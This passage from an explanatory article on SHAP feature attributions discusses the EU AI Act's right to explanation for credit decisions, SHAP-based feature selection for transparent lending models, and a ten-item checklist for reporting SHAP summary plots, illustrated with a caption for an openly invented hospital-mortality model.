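In the European Union, 54% of banks used AI to assess credit in November 2024, according to a regulator's figure that Schwartz and colleagues cite. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess credit. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act does not require SHAP or any other particular method, and a list of SHAP values alone would not explain what part the bank's staff played in the decision.

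Lenders can also use SHAP to build a model that is easier to explain. Schwartz and colleagues used it to choose ten features from the LendingClub data, 88.5% fewer than in their full XGBoost model. They trained transparent models on these ten features and report performance comparable to the full model's. One of these models, the Explainable Boosting Machine, lets a lender read an applicant's points for each feature directly from its curves, although the lender still has to decide whom to compare the applicant with.

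### What to report with a summary plot

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for methods that divide a prediction among features, and they organize these methods around five choices. The value function and the reference data matter for every SHAP plot. The path between the reference and the case matters for expected gradients, and the rule for passing credit back through a network matters for DeepSHAP. The fifth choice, how a method generates altered inputs near a case, mainly concerns methods such as LIME.

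For a summary plot of tabular data, the caption or methods section should state:

1. The type of model, its accuracy on held-out data, and which rows the plot explains.
2. The output, including the class and the units, and the base value.
3. Whether the values are marginal, conditional or path-dependent, with the software version and settings.
4. The number of background rows and how the analyst chose them.
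5. For an approximate method, the number of samples or evaluations and the estimated error.
6. The definition and units of each feature, when it was measured, and what red and blue mean for categories.
7. How many features the model has, how many the plot shows and what determines their order.
8. Which features are strongly correlated, and whether the analyst grouped or removed any.
9. How much the plot changed with retraining and new background samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* advises against presenting a single run as if it were the only explanation, and recommends reporting the spread over several.
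10. Whether a claim concerns the model's predictions or the real outcome, and what other evidence supports any claim about the outcome.

A caption can cover the most important of these in a few sentences. For an invented model of hospital deaths, it might read:

> This plot shows marginal SHAP values for 2,000 held-out patients, from an XGBoost model of death within one year (AUC 0.81). Values are in log-odds of death, relative to the model's average output of -2.2 over 100 randomly chosen training patients (shap 0.52, "interventional" setting). Red marks high feature values and, for sex, women. The plot includes the 12 features, out of 40, with the largest mean absolute SHAP values. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure are strongly correlated and swapped places in 9 of 25 retrained models. The values describe the model's predictions, not the effects of treatment.
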